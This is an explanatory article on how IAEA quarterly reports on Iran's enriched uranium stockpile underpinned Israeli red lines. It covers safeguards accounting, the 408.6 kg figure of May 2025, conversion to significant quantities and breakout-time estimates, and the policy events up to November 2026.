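# IAEA reports as the public measure behind Israeli red lines on Iran

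## The IAEA, Iran's obligations and the Israeli threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear programmes on behalf of its member governments. Its Director General reports to them on Iran every quarter, and for years those reports gave the weight of Iran's uranium at each enrichment level on a given date. Israel's leaders regard an Iranian nuclear weapon as a threat to their country's existence. From 2012, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke to the UN General Assembly about how much enrichment was too much, they took the unusual approach of making threats of force in terms that could be checked against the IAEA reports.

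Iran denies wanting a bomb and insists on its right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes. *Israel, US bomb Iran* (Dawn, 2026) traces this dispute up to the outbreak of war. The IAEA's figures did not settle it, but they gave all sides the same quantities to argue about. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, the United States joined in, and the inspectors lost access to the sites where the uranium was. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Washington, London, Paris and Berlin were still pressing Tehran on 19 November 2026 to let the inspectors return.

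### Enrichment

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain one. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into centrifuges, which are cylinders spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, so gas drawn from nearer the middle is slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators pipe centrifuges together in groups called cascades, where each stage feeds its richer gas into the next.

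Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, as JNS noted in *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Weapons need about 90%. The same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for either use, as the Fordow plant, which Iran built inside a mountain, illustrates. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records what inspectors found there on 28 May 2025. In one unit, up to 870 IR-6 centrifuges were enriching natural uranium to 5%. In the other, about 1,000 older centrifuges were enriching uranium from 5% to 20%, and up to 350 IR-6 centrifuges were taking it from 20% to 60%.

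Iran could also speed up enrichment without adding centrifuges. Until December 2024, the cascades at Fordow that produced 60% enriched uranium were fed with uranium enriched to 5%. Iran then switched to 20% feed, and monthly output of 60% enriched uranium rose to more than 34 kg.

Journalists often call 60% enrichment "a short step" from weapons grade, which is about 90%. Most of the work of making bomb material lies in the first stage, which also makes reactor fuel. A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, must remove roughly 844 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4.5%, about 144 more to reach 60%, and another 4 to reach 90%. These figures are idealised, because real cascades lose some uranium-235 in the waste and the work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed.

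Inspectors who see centrifuges running learn very little about what they are for. Even uranium enriched to 20% has a civilian use, since Iran makes fuel from it for a research reactor in Tehran. Inspectors can establish how much uranium Iran has and how highly enriched it is, and later threats depended on those two figures.

### Who measures, who votes, who can act

The IAEA's technical staff, the Secretariat, works under the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. Its inspectors, 124 of whom were designated for Iran in May 2025, visit plants, weigh and sample material, and check it against what Iran has declared. The Secretariat writes the reports and can state in them that it found uranium particles where there should be none, or that it cannot account for something, but the Board of Governors formally judges what such findings amount to.

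The Board consists of 35 governments, and their votes are political decisions. On 12 June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*. This "non-compliance finding" does not by itself report Iran to the UN Security Council. That took another resolution, which the Board passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

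The gap of almost fifteen months arose because the Board in practice chooses when to report non-compliance to the Council. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires the report (the Board "shall report"), but the Board put it off in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece.

The Security Council is the only body in this chain that can issue binding orders, including sanctions. To do so, it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council told Tehran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions. A repeat looks unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes and, as the Arms Control Association reported in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), joined Iran in condemning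 the 2026 referral.

For a government in Israel's position, the upper two tiers were slow and depended on other states' votes, but the Secretariat could report the size of Iran's stockpile without a majority's approval.

The measure behind the Israeli threats was public partly because diplomats leak IAEA reports, which journalists usually obtain before the agency releases them. The IAEA marked its report of 31 May 2025 "For official use only" and released it to the public on 11 June, when the Board met. Reuters, in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), described a confidential report on 13 November 2026, the day the agency circulated it. The Iranian news site Tabnak printed what it presented as the text in Persian, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) (roughly, "Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors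 and the Security Council").

### Three layers of obligation

Iran took on its duties towards the inspectors in three layers, and they did not all fail at once.

The oldest of Iran's obligations rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In exchange they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of progress towards disarmament. Iran is one of 190 parties, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and the treaty obliges it to keep a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, Iran declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify that it has not diverted any from peaceful use. The agreement has no expiry date. When Iran's president signed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, Grossi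 replied that no circumstances permit a state to suspend its safeguards agreement, according to the text in Tabnak.

Under a safeguards agreement, routine inspections cover the sites a state has declared, so a government could keep a site from inspectors by not declaring it. The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, after it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. States that choose to accept the protocol give the agency more information, for instance on uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it for only some of the years since.

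Iran took on further obligations under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal it concluded on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. The deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%. Ten years later, according to the Hürriyet Daily News, Iran held roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The deal also introduced monitoring that went beyond ordinary safeguards agreements. Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request, and they kept count of Iran's rotor tubes and bellows, which are centrifuge parts. In return, the UN sanctions were suspended.

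President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments step by step on 8 May 2019, and on 23 February 2021 it abandoned the rest, including the Additional Protocol. After that, inspectors could not track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

Inspectors could still enter the declared plants because the safeguards agreement remained in force. In late May 2025 they were at Natanz and Fordow, checking which cascades were running and what material they were fed. The IAEA put Iran's total enriched stock on 17 May at 9,247.6 kg, a small part of which was based on Iran's own estimates. Although much of the monitoring ended when the deal collapsed, the IAEA continued for another four years to report, every quarter and somewhat less precisely, the one quantity that Israel's threats referred to.

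### A state outside the treaty

Israel has never joined the NPT. It belongs to the IAEA but has no safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though foreign governments and analysts widely assume it has them. When Israeli leaders cited the IAEA's figures for Iran's stockpile, they were relying on inspections that Iran had accepted under the NPT.

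Iranian officials point this out often. Their complaint about fairness has force, and it makes it harder for Israel to present itself as the injured party when Iran breaks a treaty rule. But it doesn't change the figures in the IAEA's reports, which were useful to Israel because accepting them took much less trust than accepting a claim from Israeli intelligence. They came from inspectors whom Iran itself had admitted, so they could persuade people in Washington or Berlin who would have discounted the same numbers from Israel.

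### Red lines and triggers

A red line is a stated act or level beyond which a government says or implies that it will use force. In *Crossing the Red Line* (2014), Todd Robinson, Paul Diehl and Tyler Pack distinguish lines that deter from lines that compel. The other side can obey a deterrent line by staying where it is, but must change course to obey a compelling one, which lies somewhere other than where it already stands or is expected to end up. They cite Israel's line on highly enriched uranium as one drawn in anticipation of future behaviour. Iran was moving towards that line and would have to stop to obey it.

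For the threat to work, the trigger has to be something people can observe. Iran must know what to refrain from and expect Israel to notice a violation. Third countries must be able to tell whether an attack follows from the stated terms or from some other motive. And failing to act can embarrass the Israeli government only if others can see that the line was crossed. A line such as "Iran must not build a bomb" is hard to monitor, because a weapon can be assembled in a workshop that no inspector has heard of, and the first outside evidence might be a test explosion. Large-scale uranium enrichment, at least until 2025, took place in halls that inspectors visited. A line on enrichment also applies earlier in the process than a line on the weapon.

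American warnings were less specific than Israel's red lines. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, quotes President Biden's promise that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch" and his envoy Robert Malley's warning against nuclear advances that came "too close for comfort". Outsiders could not tell how many kilograms of enriched uranium would be too close, so Tehran had to guess while Washington remained free to decide.

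The vagueness has an advantage, because a government that knows exactly where the line is can go right up to it. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects more fundamentally to the focus on tangible indicators. He argues that American strategists in the Cold War counted Soviet missiles and hunted for loopholes in arms treaties but neglected the Soviet goals they needed to know to interpret the numbers. He sees the same focus in policy towards Iran, with too much effort spent on where to put the line.

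The size of Iran's stockpile is probably weak evidence of whether anyone in Tehran has decided to build a weapon. But if Israel tied its threat to Iran's intentions, only Israeli intelligence could judge whether the line had been crossed, and everyone else would have to take its word. A threshold in kilograms of enriched uranium was a compromise between a trigger outsiders could check and one that tracked what Israel feared, and it depended on Iran continuing to let inspectors in.

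### Chronology

Two of the dates below differ from those in some coverage. ABP Live treats the June 2025 finding as the Board's first against Iran, but the Board made an earlier one in 2005. The Arms Control Association places the 2025 finding in June 2026, but that was the month of a separate resolution requiring Iran to declare its remaining uranium. Most entries on the 2026 war follow *Timeline* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

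| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance for the first time | Board resolution GOV/2005/77 |
| 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council; sanctions follow | Arms Control Association |
| 27 September 2012 | Netanyahu sets out a red line on enrichment at the UN | Address to the General Assembly |
| 14 July 2015 | Iran and six powers agree the JCPOA | IAEA |
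| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA begins verifying Iran's JCPOA commitments | IAEA |
| 8 May 2018 | Trump announces US withdrawal from the deal | IAEA |
| 8 May 2019 | Iran starts dropping its JCPOA commitments | IAEA |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran drops the remaining commitments and the Additional Protocol | IAEA |
| June 2022 | Iran has the IAEA's JCPOA monitoring equipment removed | IAEA |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board again finds Iran in non-compliance | UN Geneva |
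| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel strikes Iranian nuclear sites; the US hits three on 22 June | Tabnak |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA decides to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran | Tabnak |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | Tabnak |
| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree inspection procedures in Cairo | Tabnak |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions return | Arms Control Association |
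| 20 November 2025 | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void | Tabnak |
| 27 February 2026 | Oman announces that Iran has agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium | Dawn |
| 28 February 2026 | The US and Israel attack Iran, beginning a new war | Xinhua |
| 21 March 2026 | The US and Israel strike the Natanz enrichment facility | Xinhua |
| 8 April 2026 | Iran and the US agree a two-week ceasefire | Xinhua |
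| June 2026 | Iran and the US sign a memorandum of understanding; talks later stall | Xinhua |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | The Straits Times |
| 12–15 September 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant | JNS |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no declared material | Hürriyet Daily News |

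## How inspectors arrive at a stockpile figure

By the IAEA's count, Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 17 May 2025. The figure comes from GOV/2025/24, the quarterly report that Grossi sent to governments two weeks later. The report's annex and footnotes show nearly all the working. The procedure is closer to an audit than to a weighing of the whole stock on the day. Iran keeps the accounts, and the inspectors test them by weighing, sampling and sealing.

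### Iran's accounts

For accounting purposes, a nuclear plant consists of one or more zones, called material balance areas, and the operator keeps a ledger for each. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the ledger must show every addition and removal, every measurement used in a stock count and every later correction. Operators enter uranium in batches, and each entry should have a weighing record, a laboratory result or a delivery receipt to support it.

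The "book inventory" is the amount of uranium that should be at the plant, based on the last full count plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. Inspectors update it on their visits. They compare the ledger with the plant's operating logs and with the reports the Iranian government sends to the IAEA, so a false entry would have to match several other sets of records to go unnoticed. Because records can agree with each other and still be wrong, inspectors also measure the uranium.

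### Weighing and sampling

Enriched UF6 leaves the cascades as a gas, and operators cool it until it solidifies in a steel cylinder. The cylinder's contents keep changing while it is connected to the pipework. Once the operators detach it, inspectors can weigh it and subtract the weight of the empty cylinder.

Inspectors cannot tell from the weight alone how enriched the uranium is. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of known energies, so an inspector with a detector can estimate the enrichment through the cylinder wall. This is quick, but the uncertainty is 1 to 10%, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Laboratory analysis reduces it to between 0.1 and 1%. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6*, by Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, describes how inspectors at centrifuge plants check mass and enrichment on the spot and also take samples for analysis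 elsewhere.

Chemists at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, dissolve the sample, measure what fraction of it is uranium, and then use a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, to find the share of uranium-235. The IAEA has said results usually take three weeks or longer, mostly because of the time it takes to ship samples out of Iran. The report was dated two weeks after 17 May, so unless inspectors analysed the last samples on site, some laboratory results were probably still outstanding when the IAEA issued the figure.

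The IAEA reported 408.6 kg without an error margin. If every cylinder had been mismeasured by 10% in the same direction, the total would have been off by about 41 kg, roughly what the agency treats as enough for one bomb after further enrichment. With the laboratory's error of 1% or less, the total would be off by at most about 4 kg.

Inspectors don't normally check every container in a large store. The IAEA glossary gives a formula for how many they need:

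n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing a theft, and D is the number of containers someone would have to empty to get a worrying amount. In an imaginary store of 60 cylinders with 10 kg in each, a 90% chance of catching the removal of 40 kg means that β is 0.1 and D is 4, so the inspectors check 27 cylinders. For the same chance of catching the removal of a single cylinder's contents, they would need to check 54.

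The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a tampered cylinder will notice. That is safe to assume if the cylinder is empty, but not if someone has removed 1% of the contents, which a hand-held detector would miss. Inspectors therefore give most cylinders in the sample a quick check and send material from a few to the laboratory. They verified all of Iran's 60% uranium output rather than a sample.

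### Seals, cameras and monitors

After measuring a cylinder of uranium, inspectors can seal it so that they only have to check the seal on the next visit. Some seals are loops of metal wire with a unique number and unique markings on the body. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a fibre-optic loop and logs each opening. Cameras record activity when no agency staff are present.

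Inspectors aim to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where an item has been and what people have done with it. If a seal is broken, they can no longer rely on their earlier measurement of the contents and have to measure again. The break does not prove theft, since a forklift driver could have caused it by accident. Losing access to a stockpile is so damaging because it interrupts this record, and without the record inspectors cannot be sure that an earlier weight is still correct.

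For some years the agency also measured the enrichment of the gas as it flowed. It installed its first online enrichment monitor at Natanz in time for the start of the JCPOA in January 2016. A gamma detector on the pipe measured the uranium-235, pressure and temperature sensors gave the total amount of gas, and a computer calculated the enrichment level from these readings. The parts sat in sealed boxes coated in a special paint that would show tampering. If Iran had gone above the deal's 3.67% limit, the agency could have known without waiting for laboratory results.

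The monitor was less precise than laboratory analysis. Uranium also settles on the inside of the pipes and gives off the same signal as the gas. Specialists can subtract the signal from the deposits, but that takes time and adds uncertainty. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is trying to solve this problem with a new prototype (PNNL, 2026). The monitor did not contribute to the May 2025 figure because Iran had the agency's JCPOA monitoring equipment removed in June 2022.

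### The yearly count

Once a year the operators stop relying on the ledger and count what is there. They list every item, and inspectors arrive during the count or soon after it to verify the list. The difference between the ledger and the count is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 3,000 kg of uranium, takes in 5,000 kg and ships out 4,000 kg. Its records then show 4,000 kg. If the count comes to 3,990 kg, 10 kg are unaccounted for.

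For sealed items such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or deliberate wrongdoing. At an enrichment plant the difference is almost never zero, because scales and samples have errors and some uranium sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its balance. For the 5,000 kg that passed through the imaginary plant, that is 10 kg, so a shortfall of 10 kg would be unremarkable. A shortfall of 40 kg would be four times the expected error, and inspectors would want an explanation.

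If a government diverted uranium and left the records alone, some container would hold less than the amount on its label, and an inspector who measured that container would find the shortfall. If the government also lowered the recorded stock to match, every container would agree with its label. The loss would then appear only as material unaccounted for, which could be mistaken for measurement error. The same percentage error amounts to more kilograms at a larger plant, so more diverted material could go undetected there.

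The margin of error is small for Iran's most sensitive material. If the 0.2% applied to a stock of 408.6 kg, it would amount to less than 1 kg. The margin is larger for low-enriched uranium, because there are tonnes of it, but a bomb would also require much more of it.

### Rebuilding 408.6 kg

Iran made 60% uranium at Fordow and at the Natanz pilot plant in the three months before the report. The IAEA reported that Fordow produced 166.6 kg of UF6 at that level between 8 February and 16 May and that the Natanz plant produced 19.2 kg, for a total of 185.8 kg. About 67.5% of the mass of UF6 is uranium and the rest is fluorine, so Iran had added 125.4 kg of uranium.

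The annex to the report gives the stock at each enrichment level before and after. In kilograms of uranium in the form of UF6:

| Enrichment level | 8 February 2025 | Fed into centrifuges | Produced | Reclassified | 17 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,927.0 | −1,260.4 | +554.9 | – | 2,221.4 |
| Up to 5% | 3,655.4 | −594.6 | +2,456.3 | −8.3 | 5,508.8 |
| Up to 20% | 606.8 | −378.2 | +45.9 | – | 274.5 |
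| Up to 60% | 274.8 | – | +125.4 | +8.3 | 408.6 |

The bottom row adds up to 408.5, a tenth less than the reported total because of rounding. The row above it shows that the new material came from uranium enriched to 20%. Iran fed 378.2 kg of it into the centrifuges, and its stock at that level fell by more than half.

The 8.3 kg in the "reclassified" column is uranium that Iran had enriched to only about 5%. It was contained in 12.3 kg of UF6 that was mixed at Fordow with highly enriched gas that operators had emptied out of the cascades. The resulting cylinder held uranium enriched to between 20 and 60%. The agency had no category for that, so it counted the whole cylinder in its 60% category. The 8.3 kg makes up about a sixteenth of the 133.8 kg increase that newspapers reported.

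Other choices made the figure smaller. The agency left out a small amount of UF6 enriched to between 20 and 60% that results when staff at the pilot plant mix and sample material. It also listed separately 2.0 kg of 60% uranium that was no longer UF6, most of it in targets that Iran had irradiated in the Tehran research reactor. All these adjustments together come to a few per cent of the stock, which could affect whether Iran had passed exactly 400 kg but makes little difference to how many bombs the material could yield.

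The figures for 17 May are best read as ledger balances, because the table's columns agree to within a tenth of a kilogram across several tonnes of uranium, and separate weighings of the opening and closing stocks would hardly ever match that closely. The inspectors' measurements are used in individual ledger entries, some of which have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Measured and estimated

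The 60% uranium is the best-documented part of the stock. The agency based its production figures on what inspectors verified when the cylinders came off the process, so it did not have to rely on Iran's word for how much had gone into them. Inspectors had verified all the UF6 at this level that Iran had produced at Fordow since 21 November 2022 (432.3 kg) and at the pilot plant since 14 April 2021 (235.5 kg). UF6 still collecting in a connected cylinder on 17 May would presumably have been counted later, so the figure may have been slightly lower than actual production.

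For nearly everything else made that quarter, the agency reported Iran's estimates. Iran estimated that the main plant at Natanz produced 2,671.3 kg of UF6 enriched to 5%. Until February 2021, the JCPOA had allowed inspectors to verify low-enriched uranium while it was still inside the process. After that, they could verify the product only once it came out, and could only estimate what remained in the pipes, centrifuges and connected cylinders.

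As a result, the agency could no longer establish precisely how much enriched uranium Iran had on any given day, and it did not say what percentage of the 9,247.6 kg total was based on Iran's estimates. The total also covers uranium in oxide, fuel, targets and scrap, and only 4.4% of it was uranium enriched to 60% in the form of UF6. The often-cited "more than nine tonnes of enriched uranium" is therefore the less certain number, and most of that material is far from weapons grade.

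Inspectors do eventually test the estimates. Since February 2021 they have verified more than 19,500 kg of 5% UF6 from the main Natanz plant after it left the process. An honest mistake by the operators would come to light within months. Uranium siphoned off before its first weighing would be harder to detect, because inspectors would have to notice that the plant was producing less than it should for the amount it took in.

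Outsiders can try a crude version of that check. At Fordow, Iran reported feeding 560.3 kg of UF6 enriched to 20% into its IR-6 centrifuges. The centrifuges produced the 166.6 kg at 60% and, by Iran's estimate, 396.9 kg of leftovers at up to 5%, for a total of 563.5 kg. The output exceeds the input by 3.2 kg, about half a per cent, so no material appears to be missing. This is weak evidence, though, because Iran supplied every number in the sum except the 166.6 kg. The published enrichment levels are also only ceilings ("up to 5%"), so readers cannot balance the uranium-235 as inspectors with the exact values can.

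### A restricted report that everyone has read

The "For official use only" marking on the cover of the IAEA's reports has a legal basis. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, forbids the agency to share what it learns from inspections, except with the Board and staff who need it. The agency may publish summarised figures if the Board approves and "the States directly concerned agree thereto". Read strictly, this would let Iran veto publication of its stockpile figures.

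The IAEA has therefore been careful about what it releases. In *Report On Iran Nuclear Safeguards Sent to Agency´s Board* (2006), it announced a new report but said it could not release the text unless the Board decided otherwise. It attached the same notice to a report in 2010. By 2025 the Board was routinely lifting the restriction at its quarterly meetings. It released a companion IAEA report from the previous quarter this way on 5 March 2025, and it continued the practice after the inspections ended, releasing another report on 10 June 2026.

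GOV/2025/24 leaked on Saturday 31 May 2025, the day it was dated, when the Associated Press published the 408.6 kg figure from a copy it had seen. *Iran increases stock of near weapons-grade uranium, UN nuclear agency says* (Liechtenstein, 2025) already included a statement from Netanyahu's office, which rarely issues one on the Sabbath. According to DW, several news agencies had seen the report. A few hours later, Liechtenstein's *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says* added a joint protest by Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation. In his statement to the Board on 9 June (IAEA, 2025), Grossi spoke openly about the "rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium" detailed in the report, two days before the report was officially available to the public.

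Iran has complained about such leaks for twenty years. Kazem Gharibabadi, then its envoy in Vienna, pointed out that the agency posts its reports on an internal site open only to member states, according to IRNA's *Iran to legally pursue leak of IAEA confidential report, envoy says*. His Russian colleague Mikhail Ulyanov claimed in June 2020 that a report had reached Western news agencies within minutes. He concluded in TASS's *Iranian report leak reveals lack of confidentiality in IAEA* that the confidentiality rules no longer worked.

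Gharibabadi set out the case at length in a letter to Grossi, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). He objected to the amount of detail in the reports and to the leaks. He also recalled that Iran had asked the agency in 2005 to bear in mind "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". That worry is hard to dismiss after June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed facilities whose centrifuge halls the IAEA had described cascade by cascade. But both governments have their own intelligence services, and neither needed an IAEA report to find Natanz.

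The figure was public for most purposes. All the member governments, including Iran's friends, had the same text, so a diplomat who gave reporters a false number would have risked exposure the same day and again when the Board released the report. The number that the news agencies printed on 31 May matched the official text. Iran had every reason to attack the number if it was wrong, but the Iranian statements that reporters quoted did not dispute the weight of the 60% uranium. Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, rejected many of the report's findings, but in the reply quoted in OPB's *Iranian FM stresses cooperation after watchdog report on rising uranium stockpile* (2025), he argued from how closely the agency was watching Iran. By his count, 493 of its 682 inspections across 32 states had taken place there.

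The arrangement is still a fragile basis for a threat tied to the stockpile figure. No rule obliges a diplomat to show a reporter the report, and the Board could decide to keep one restricted. Early readers also get the headline figures without the footnotes. The Associated Press stories gave the total of 9,247.6 kg as an estimate, but did not explain that part of the estimate came from Iran. Readers could not find out how much of the total inspectors had verified until 11 June, eleven days after the political argument began.

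The stockpile kept growing in the meantime. Between February and May, Iran produced about 1.3 kg of uranium enriched to 60% a day. At that rate, it would have added 18 kg by the time governments received the report and 32 kg by the time the public could read it. If Israel had set a red line at 420 kg, for example, Iran would probably have crossed it before news agencies reported a figure below it. The agency later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg on 13 June, the day Israel attacked.

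## How kilograms of uranium are converted into bombs

The IAEA reports Iran's uranium in kilograms, but governments making threats and the journalists covering them want to talk about bombs. Anyone converting kilograms into bombs has to decide how much uranium a bomb takes, how far the existing stock is from weapons grade, and how fast Iran's centrifuges could enrich it the rest of the way. These choices can more than double the estimated number of bombs, or halve it, for the same stock of uranium.

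### Twenty-five kilograms

The conversion usually starts from the "significant quantity", which for highly enriched uranium (20% or more) is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA defines it in its glossary as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for uranium lost in turning the gas into metal and shaping it. It is not a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement.

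At 60% enrichment, 41.7 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235 (25 ÷ 0.6 = 41.7). This is the figure given in news reports as "42 kg for one bomb". At 90%, 27.8 kg of uranium contains the same amount of uranium-235.

Iran's stock was 408.6 kg on 17 May 2025, according to inspectors and operators' ledgers. Dividing by 42 kg gives 9.7 significant quantities, or 9.8 with the unrounded 41.7 kg. That is enough for nine complete bombs, or ten if the figure is rounded. *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Norman, 2025) reported ten. Al Majalla's *Iran has enough material to build 10 nuclear bombs* has ten in the headline and nine in the text. The agency later estimated the stock at 440.9 kg on 13 June, which is 10.6 significant quantities. Grossi spoke of as many as ten bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable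 to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

Even nine is a slightly high estimate, because the agency's category is "up to 60%" and some of the uranium may be less enriched. Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, uses 54% in its calculations. At that enrichment, the May stock contained 8.8 significant quantities.

People also miscalculate how many weapons a stockpile could yield. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) criticizes an estimate that The Economist attributed to Aviv Kochavi, then head of Israeli military intelligence. According to that estimate, Iran's 100 kg of 20% uranium would be enough for up to four weapons after further enrichment. But 100 kg at 20% contains only 20 kg of uranium-235, less than the 25 kg in one significant quantity. Dividing the full 100 kg by 25 gives four, but ignores the enrichment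 level.

Another error is to count the fluorine in UF6 as uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington think tank, gave Iran's 60% enriched stock in May 2024 as 142.1 kg of uranium, or 210.2 kg of UF6. At 42 kg of uranium per bomb, that is enough for three bombs, but dividing the UF6 figure by 42 wrongly gives five.

### Separative work

The 42 kg rule applies to uranium that must be enriched further to reach weapons grade. Counting the atoms removed so far overstates how much of the enrichment work is done, because some atoms take much more sorting to remove than others.

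Nor is the change in enrichment level a good measure of effort. A centrifuge full of pure uranium-238 would enrich nothing, although it would be running exactly as usual, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941 by assigning a "value" to gas at each enrichment level, so that a machine's work is the value it adds. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the standard formulas:

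V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in them. The value V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope, because producing nearly pure gas of either isotope takes a lot of sorting. The result is in separative work units (SWU).

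The amount of feed depends on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste. Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gives the balance:

F / P = (p − w) / (f − w)

To produce 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from 60% material, leaving 0.3% in the waste, operators need 0.897 ÷ 0.597 = 1.50 kg of feed and produce 0.50 kg of waste. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 0.081 for the feed, so the work is 1.758 + 2.900 − 0.122 = 4.5 SWU. Producing the same kilogram from natural uranium takes 194.6 SWU, so enrichment to 60% accounts for about 98% of the work.

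The same calculation for one significant quantity, or 27.8 kg at 90%, gives:

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Share of work already done | Work left (SWU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,229 | 0% | 5,407 |
| 5% | 530 | 71% | 1,543 |
| 20% | 126 | 91% | 513 |
| 60% | 42 | 98% | 126 |

The shares for 5% and 20% are the "70%" and "90%" on the drawing of a bomb that Netanyahu showed the UN in 2012. Neither percentage appears in the IAEA's reports, but the anonymous *Bibi's Bomb* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) showed that both follow from the enrichment levels in those reports. The percentages are easy to misread, because even a single gram of 20% uranium is "90% of the way". They are alarming only if there is enough material.

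Published estimates vary a little on how much of the work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done in 60% uranium. Holdren gets 97% because he aims for 93% enrichment. Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gets 99%. He calculates that enriching the 440.9 kg to 60% took about 55,330 SWU and that upgrading all of it to 90% would take 564 more, while Holdren calculates 1,500 SWU for nearly the same stock. Goldston does not state how much uranium-235 he leaves in the waste, but the formula reproduces his 564 if the waste is still 20% enriched. Operators in a hurry might well accept that, since they would save more than half the remaining work and could enrich the waste again later.

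### Breakout time

Breakout time is the estimated time needed to turn an existing stockpile into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium. The arithmetic is simple:

breakout time = work left ÷ (number of centrifuges × annual output of each)

Goldston estimates from IAEA data that one cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges does 912 SWU a year. At that rate, the cascade would take 50 days to do the 126 SWU in the bottom row of the table. It would take 205 days starting from uranium enriched to 20%, and about 20 months starting from 5%.

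Goldston gets 25 days from 60% with the same cascade. His figure differs because he leaves the waste at 20%, which cuts the work to about 62 SWU per bomb but raises the uranium needed from 42 kg to 49 kg. He therefore counts nine bombs in 440.9 kg, rather than the ten and a half that 42 kg per bomb would give. Iran could have had enough uranium for its first bomb sooner or for more bombs in total, and analysts who quote only one number are assuming which it would have chosen.

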